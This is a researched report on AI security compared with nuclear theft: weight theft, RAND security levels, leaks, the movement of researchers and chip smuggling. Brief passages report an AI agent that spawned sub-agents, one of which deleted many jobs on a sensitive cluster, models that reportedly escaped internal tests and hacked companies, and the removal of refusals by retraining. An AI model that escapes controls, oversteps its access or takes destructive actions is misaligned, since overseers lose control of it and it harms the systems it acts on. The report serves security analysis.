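Other disagreements will probably last, because nobody can let a group try to build a bomb just to measure its chances. The young physicists at Livermore produced a credible design in the 1960s, but they had a major laboratory's support and built nothing. The aims of groups that don't yet exist are even harder to determine. Bunn thought that no group before the late 1980s had both the ambition and the ability, so an analyst in 1980 could have reviewed the previous 35 years and found no one to worry about. *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016) sets out opposing views of the threat. Lauder, who had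 run the CIA's nonproliferation centre, argued that it was growing.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about the probability of an attack. Mueller supports securing fissile material, keeping reliable inventories and improving nuclear forensics, which he considers fairly cheap. The two sides differ over how much more to spend. If an attack would cause a $4 trillion loss, a 1% chance per decade has an expected cost of $40 billion, which would justify a large programme. With Mueller's even chances and six attempts, the expected cost is about $23 million, which would justify little extra spending.

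### The official view in 2024

A National Academies committee published a new assessment in 2024 at Congress's request. The committee did not foresee an imminent nuclear terrorist attack and gave no probability of one. It found that the measures that had kept the risk down needed "fresh attention and enhancement", and that the government had gaps in its ability to intercept nuclear material and to cope with an attack.

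The committee's main worry was that officials were losing interest in nuclear terrorism. American defence and intelligence agencies were moving people and money from terrorism to competition with China and Russia. No single agency was in charge of preventing nuclear terrorism, so the White House had to coordinate the agencies involved. Russia had stopped cooperating on nonproliferation, and countries with little experience of guarding nuclear material were starting to build nuclear power plants. The committee thought terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear one, because hospitals and industry have the radioactive material that a dirty bomb requires.

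The committee also concluded that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a government helped them or lost control of its nuclear weapons or material. An agency that watches only governments, or only terrorists, could therefore miss a plot that involves both.

Iran is the obvious case to watch because it sponsors armed groups and inspectors have lost track of its enriched uranium since the 2025 bombing. Its leaders have the reasons Lieber and Press describe for not giving any away. But Press acknowledged that if Iran's government fell after acquiring a bomb, a rogue commander might end up with it. A rogue commander could get the uranium the same way, and the threat of retaliation would do little to prevent this because there might be no government left to threaten.

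## Theft of AI model weights

A group that steals highly enriched uranium (HEU) still has to build a bomb, whereas stolen AI model weights are a finished product that will run on any suitable set of chips. The thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original, so no inventory can reveal the theft. For these reasons, much of the work on AI security aims to keep weights inside the developer's own computers.

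### Why weights are worth stealing

Model weights are expensive to produce but can be copied in hours. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that shaped most later work on the subject, estimated that training GPT-4 would have taken a single AI chip thousands of years.

A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but this is rarely much of an obstacle. Many employees have to know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

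Anyone who steals a model's weights also avoids most of the developer's safeguards. Developers block dangerous requests with separate programs called classifiers, which are not part of the weights. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, because of its hacking ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ in how much the classifiers block. Anyone who stole the public model would therefore have the restricted one too. Training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it to comply.

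The developer cannot close a thief's account or watch what the thief does. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, described the same problem with models that developers publish on purpose, since people can run them on their own or rented computers, where misuse is harder to monitor.

Hardly anyone needs to read the whole weights file, which helps the defender. Most employees only need to send the model questions and get answers, and they can do this through software that won't let them copy anything. However, RAND found, in its later work on algorithmic insights, that techniques are harder to contain.

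### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, or if enough of the experts vouched for it.

| Category | Vectors | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making a computer obey the attacker |
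| Compromising credentials | 4 | Getting hold of an employee's login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that checks logins |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or entrance |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking AI software, or imitating a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines that are cut off from the internet |
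| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion or planted employees |

The nuclear thefts fall into the last three rows. A.Q. Khan worked for one of Urenco's suppliers, and the people who took Soviet uranium were mostly employees or had help from one. An AI developer has to guard against those three categories and the six digital ones. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in.

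RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by what they can do and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor logins, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
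| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The definitions become more cautious at higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

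The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. At the extremes of opinion on SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights had to come down to the low tens. Outsiders can't settle these disputes from the record of past attacks because, like the record of uranium thefts, it is incomplete. Many of the national security experts said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

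### Limits on outgoing data

The sheer size of the weights makes one defence unusually effective. Take a model with one trillion parameters, as the individual numbers in the weights are called, and suppose that each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time it takes to leave the building depends on the connection:

- at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours
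- at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

At the higher speed, a thief could finish copying the weights in an evening, while at the lower speed the developer would have three months to notice. If hardware enforces the speed limit, the thief can't bypass it by taking over a computer inside the developer's network. The limit needs a generous margin because a compressed copy of the weights would take less time to send out.

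Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from the Luch plant in 25 to 30 small amounts, and a patient thief could send out model weights the same way. But Smirnov's managers didn't know how much uranium the plant lost in normal operation, while an AI developer knows the size of the weights file and can calculate the shortest time a theft would take.

A limit on outgoing data also restricts the model's answers. Models produce text in tokens of about four characters, so 1 megabit per second allows roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for several hundred conversations at once. That might suit a research team. But a public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes of text daily, four times the size of the model. A limit high enough for that traffic would also let a thief send out the weights in six hours.

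Dividing the service among a hundred sites, each with its own limit, would raise the time needed to steal the weights from any one site to 25 days, but the developer would then have a hundred copies to guard. This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it, and each side could be right about a different kind of use.

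Network limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a copy. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the developer needs searches and rules about devices as well.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for the highest level, SL5. It describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The paper is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and draws on security staff from AI developers, data centres and government. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

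This first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, starting with buildings. Anything connected to the protected network has to be in a "Red Zone", built to rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices.

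The network has no connection to the internet. Inside it, the weights are stored in "Weight Enclaves", which are even more isolated. Each enclave is in a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Transfers above this limit have to travel on encrypted drives. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave.

The AI chips would have to protect the weights even from their host computers. Each chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt the results before sending them out. It would also have to detect tampering. Current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and chipmakers don't promise that their commercial chips will withstand physical attack. New security features take chipmakers years to develop, so a developer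 that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

Staff would fall into five levels of sensitivity, with more vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights would need approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a major state's spies, and suggest that governments may have to help.

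Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limits on transfers might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. They also assume that the weights are much larger than whatever has to leave the enclave, which would not be true for a busy public service. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its own AI research, whose best models would be worth more inside the company than as products. For models that do serve outsiders, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run trained models. These sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so they would be less convenient than ordinary data centres.

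The standard is a voluntary draft, and a company that adopts it alone pays costs that its competitors avoid. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, wants the United States to make securing model weights a national project. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will make weaker attackers more dangerous, so the threat to weights will not come only from major states.

### What developers can stop now

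In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic said it protected its most capable models against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It listed ten main controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a rule that staff devices run only approved software. Privileged users of its cloud systems have to log in again every hour.

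Anthropic also said it was not trying to stop state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because it has little to do with skill. It covers any insider who has standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or who can ask for temporary access. By that definition Smirnov, whose job was to weigh uranium, would have been a sophisticated insider. This is a large exception, because insiders took part in every documented theft of weapon-usable nuclear material. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, so Anthropic's stated aims fall somewhat short of it.

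In its next report, in August, Anthropic left the scope unchanged and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the most capable states from stealing model weights (ai.rud.is). Anthropic knows its own defences well but can only guess at its competitors', and it has some interest in not looking worse than they do. Still, a company gains little by admitting that a foreign government could steal from it, and the statement is consistent with RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach in 2024.

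The August report also explained why protecting weights is getting harder. Developers are adding computing capacity at many providers, some of them less secure than others. Models are improving faster than defences. And as developers make it harder to use or copy a model by other means, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The public version leaves out the caveats to six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how well those controls work.

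One incident suggests that the monitoring of insiders has gaps. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an open-ended task to an AI agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, which a thief would have taken care to avoid. It believes the deletions were accidental but has no record to check.

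In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) complained that Anthropic's weight security was "still stuck" at the level the company had set for earlier models. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy also refers to SL4 and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic therefore recommends more for the industry than it has achieved itself.

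### Leaks so far

The best-known leak of model weights required no hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum, and anyone could download them. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

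RAND counts LLaMA as one of the most capable models of its time and calls the leak irreversible. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it couldn't reach the copies on people's own computers. Inspectors had the same problem with the electronic files of Khan's network. The leak probably did little harm, because the models were not very dangerous, and in July 2023 Meta published their successor for almost anyone to use. RAND says a leak from Mistral, a French developer, is arguably a second case. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither case shows how well a developer can guard weights it keeps to itself.

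In April 2026 outsiders got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, but not to its weights. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors exploited a flaw in a platform and obtained an access key. They worked for data-labelling companies that Anthropic paid to rate its models' answers. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

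The contractors had a capability that Anthropic's policy denied them, so this was a leak. But the model stayed on Anthropic's computers, so the company could end the leak by closing the route they had used. It could not have done that if they had copied the weights. The incident also shows that a supplier with weak security can undo a company's precautions, as happened to Urenco with Khan. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who used its feedback platforms. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

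As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from a developer's own systems. In the major case that American agencies publicised that autumn, they accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting the models' answers, rather than stealing weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

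That accusation is weak evidence that those companies did not have the weights, since a company with the weights would have less need to collect so many answers. It is little evidence about whether intelligence agencies had them, because an agency might steal a model and not share it. A theft can also go unnoticed, and a developer that notices one might keep quiet. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would make the unauthorised removal of weights a "critical safety incident", but a developer can only report a theft it has detected.

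A model could also carry out a leak itself, which Thiergart and colleagues count as a kind of insider threat. This threat seems less remote since July 2026, when, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked companies.

### What a thief still needs

A thief would still need compute, mainly. A server with eight recent AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars and has more than a terabyte of fast memory, so it could hold the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A criminal group could afford to buy one, or could rent one under a false name. It would also need a few engineers who know how to run large models, but far fewer staff than it took to train the model.

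What a thief could do with a stolen model depends on how much compute is available. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. A small group that wanted help with a cyberattack or a pathogen would need far less than that. Running the model as a large public service, at a trillion tokens a day, would cost $5 million a day. Costs vary a lot between models, but running a public service would cost far more than helping a small group with the same model. A state or company that wanted to automate research with a stolen model, or to sell access to it, would need large data centres, and some states would have to obtain chips they are not allowed to buy.

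Khan's successful customers spent about a decade learning to use what he sold them. A thief who already has the chips might get a stolen model running within days, because the model is already trained and the skills for running large models are common. Stolen weights are therefore more like highly enriched uranium than centrifuge drawings.

Unlike highly enriched uranium, a stolen model soon falls behind newer versions. The thief gets one version, without the methods that produced it or the staff working on the next. Any advantage in competing with the developer may therefore last only until the next release. A thief who wants to do harm can still use all the model's original capabilities, and the model will become less dangerous only as the intended victims improve their defences.

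## Movement of AI researchers and their knowledge

A thief who steals weights still lacks the algorithmic insights needed to build the next model. Researchers carry many of these insights in their heads, and a rival may be able to acquire them legally by hiring the researchers.

### Why know-how is hard to contain

A model's weights are one large file that a developer can keep in a few known places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method may exist in code, internal documentation and people's memories at the same time, so protecting one copy does little to protect the others.

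Insights can also be very small. Under the speed limit that would make a one-terabyte model take 93 days to transfer, a ten-page description of a training method would take about a quarter of a second. Experts told RAND that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

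Other know-how is harder to move. A complete training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. But someone who helped build it knows which approaches failed, and can save a new employer from repeating them. This experience is similar to the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked.

### What a leaked technique is worth

Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If that rate continues, a developer whose methods are 16 months behind the leader's will need about four times as much compute for the same result, and one who is two years behind will need about eight times as much. If a leak closed a 16-month gap, a training run that would have cost $1 billion would cost about $250 million.

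Most leaks would be worth much less. The eight-month figure is an average for the whole field, and researchers published many of the techniques behind it, including the transformer. Only the unpublished part can leak, and any single technique is a fraction of that. If the recipient would have made the same discovery eight months later, the leak saves it only eight months.

A technique's value also depends on who receives it. A terrorist group can do little with a method for training huge models, though it could sell it. A company with good engineers and too few chips would gain a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models matched leading American ones on several tests, reportedly using about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's engineers worked out at least some of their methods themselves, so the example is better evidence that good techniques can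 make up for a shortage of chips than that leaks can.

Small groups have more use for methods that improve a finished model, because these methods are often cheap. A few people could apply such a method to a model whose weights anyone can download.

### The human channels that worried RAND's experts

RAND based its study on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, half of them remotely and in their own time. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published cases.

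The result was a list of 44 attack vectors. RAND had already listed 38 of them for weights, and the six new ones are:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- recording devices inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later passes on secrets

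The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The weakest class, an amateur with several days and $1,000, could not break into a guarded data centre but could talk to a researcher at a conference. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details their employer considers secret.

These ratings are opinions about what attackers could do, not evidence of how often anyone has done it. Nearly all the participants were security specialists, and only one was an expert in AI research. The group could reasonably assess threats but was poorly placed to judge how much a security measure would slow research.

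### Five levels and the cost of compartments

RAND's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that each person sees only what their work requires. The study defines five levels of protection for insights, against the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

| Level | How the developer divides information | What else changes for staff |
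|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special rules | Little beyond ordinary security |
| 2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training and exit procedures |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
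| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style vetting, no remote work on secret methods, living quarters on site |

The first two levels impose little burden, and many developers may already meet them. Staff would begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, while levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and level 5 prevents this for the most sensitive work. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were burdensome and weaker ones would not stop a major state. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the burden.

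AI tools can also leak information between a company's restricted projects. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may suggest lines from a project that its user has no permission to see.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in California in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. According to trial evidence described by The Wire China, he took Google's documents by pasting text and screenshots from its internal website into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Copying the material this way removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for.

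Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said more than 2,000 of these pages contained trade secrets. The secrets covered the technology for training models: Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other companies' chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that manages them. The charges did not involve any model weights.

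Ding started uploading the same month he first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu Lianzhi, a Beijing start-up. The company soon offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. The chairman later asked whether material in Google's internal library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, after several investment firms had rejected its project. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and won a place in a start-up programme run by MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm. Prosecutors said he created a false email address for a Google vice-president to give himself a reference. In November he told an audience in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world, including him, could build computing systems of this size. In his slides, he promised to copy Google's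 system and improve it.

Google was slow to catch Ding. While he was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. In early December 2023, security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video. The investigator closed the case after Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google suspended his access only after someone outside the company reported his presentation in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

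On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

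On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him, by $2,500 according to Miller (2026) or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

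On 19 October the United States imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, as VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. The government therefore did not need to prove that China was behind the theft.

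### Whether China directed Ding

To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Their evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure. He had also listed state-owned companies and a government research institute as possible customers.

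But Ding's last upload was in April, and his dealings with state bodies came in the autumn of 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Judge Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors might have done better by treating the December download as a separate theft, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury that way, so the acquittal depended partly on how they had built their case.

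No public evidence shows that a Chinese official asked Ding to take anything. Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex), and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). China could still have benefited, because state-owned companies could have bought Zhisuan's product if the company had succeeded. Khan also volunteered, but he wrote to a prime minister and Pakistan gave him a laboratory, whereas Ding founded his own company and hired two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

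It is also unclear how much leaked. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone, or even that he opened them after the upload. They did say that the product video in his MiraclePlus application showed Google's technology, and an executive there watched it. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. Ding's earlier job search also suggests that knowledge of Google's systems may be hard to use elsewhere. A recruiter told him that one Chinese company worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well, because Google builds most of its own systems.

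Ding exposed himself by advertising, like the uranium thieves who were caught because they looked for buyers. Someone who took the same files and kept quiet might have gone undetected.

### Researchers who change employers

Most know-how probably moves without any theft. American law lets people take their general skills to a new job, but it protects specific trade secrets even when the employee only remembers them. Ding's distinction between documents and knowledge was therefore only partly right. The protection for remembered secrets is hard to enforce, because a researcher who tells new colleagues which experiments failed leaves no record. Even a legal move may leak knowledge that the old employer wanted to keep from its rivals.

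Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In mid-2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such staff for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

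Some of the researchers who change companies are very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead development of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Thinking Machines, a start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). One of them returned to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. Grants were meant to keep poorly paid Soviet weapons scientists at home, but similar grants would hardly tempt AI researchers, whose employers already compete for them with enormous salaries and shares.

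Employers' two main legal tools are lawsuits and noncompete agreements, which make staff wait before joining a competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind has imposed waits of six to 12 months on some researchers. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it would fall by about 40% in six months and 65% in a year, so much of what a researcher knew would be out of date. California, where many of DeepMind's competitors are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements.

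### Movement between countries

The United States depends heavily on researchers from China, its main rival in AI. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Most seem to stay in the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers who had worked at American organisations and had papers accepted at a leading conference in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still there and ten had gone back to China. The sample is small, and more recent arrivals may behave differently.

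Stanford HAI, a university institute, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. This implies a fall of about 45% over the earlier years. More still enter the country than leave it (Fortune (2026)). Researchers who never come cannot take American secrets home, but they may help a competitor make its own discoveries.

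China has restrictions too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

### How far secrecy would hold rivals back

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), infers from the Manhattan Project that even very strict secrecy would give an AI developer only a small lead over its rivals. As a wartime government programme, the project could hide whole towns and censor its scientists' letters, which no company can do, but the Soviet Union still had at least four spies at Los Alamos.

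The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. If spying saved it about two years, as some estimates suggest, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the gap to about six. Most of the delay came from building reactors and producing plutonium. An AI company that already has enough chips faces no similar delay, which supports Ord's conclusion.

But a slight delay could still matter in AI. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, two years of better techniques are worth eight times as much compute. Keeping a technique secret for that long is difficult. Competitors can learn some ideas from the finished product, as they did with models that reason at length before they answer. They also openly hire each other's staff, which the Soviet Union could not do with the scientists at Los Alamos.

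### The case against restricting researchers

Restrictions on publishing may push researchers to join competitors, taking with them the ideas the restrictions were meant to protect. DeepMind introduced a six-month delay on publishing some sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think this made the company less attractive to scientists. The evidence is weak, because staff also blamed low morale and better offers elsewhere.

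Rules based on nationality have a worse record. The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who had studied in the United States, left for his native China during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s and helped to develop its first intercontinental ballistic missile. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which the government ended in 2022, brought mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Even in Ding's case, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). Returning to China is legal, and if Sheehan's sample is typical, a ban on hiring Chinese researchers would exclude almost nine people who stay for each one who returns.

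Freedom to leave also gives researchers some influence over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. A strict ban on joining competitors would have made his move harder, and reviewing what staff publish could discourage others from speaking up.

These objections apply most strongly to limits on where people may work or travel, and much less to measures that stop people copying documents. RAND's level 3 includes controls on taking screenshots and on copying text, which is how Ding collected his files. Researchers could still change jobs under these controls.

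## Illicit supply of AI chips and model outputs

The techniques that researchers take to a new employer are of little use without chips to train on. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, and Anthropic does not sell access to its models there. Some middlemen smuggle the chips in anyway, and others resell access to American models, whose answers Chinese developers can use as training data.

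### Export rules that kept changing

The US Commerce Department put export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, then made a weaker chip, the H20, for China. In April 2025 the department began to require a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited its own imports of the chip.

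Since 15 January 2026 the department has been willing to consider sales to China of the H200, a far more powerful chip, case by case. It previously presumed it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remained restricted. Some chips that could only be smuggled into China in 2025 can therefore now be sold there with a licence.

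### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, its general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside "fixer". The authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive that month, Fortune reported.

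Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang looked for Chinese buyers for the servers. A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment does not name, then ordered them from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled them in the United States, and they travelled through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where brokers repackaged them and sent them to China with false papers. The Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used so many servers. According to Converge Digest, the defendants allegedly hid this with fabricated records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers.

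The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. This is the only amount they explicitly say arrived, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, notes that prosecutors also describe "most of the servers" as diverted.

These are still allegations, and Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) cautions that prosecutors may not be able to prove them. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, although the company had broken export rules before. If the allegations are true, the case shows the limits of asking sellers to vet their customers, because one of Supermicro's own directors was helping the customer deceive the company.

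Vetting may work better against unfamiliar buyers. Less than two weeks later, prosecutors charged three more people with trying to send Nvidia chips to China through a company in Thailand. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia told CRN these buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it.

### How many chips have reached China

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the smuggled total in two ways.

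Epoch AI began with the supply side and found twelve cases in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged that chips were diverted or missing. The smallest involved a college student and six chips. Together the cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

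The other method starts from the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China, where such sales are legal. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these figures gives a range of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips, so this method can't be precise.

The table shows the results alongside two other estimates that Epoch AI cites, one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and one by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

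| Estimate | Years | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
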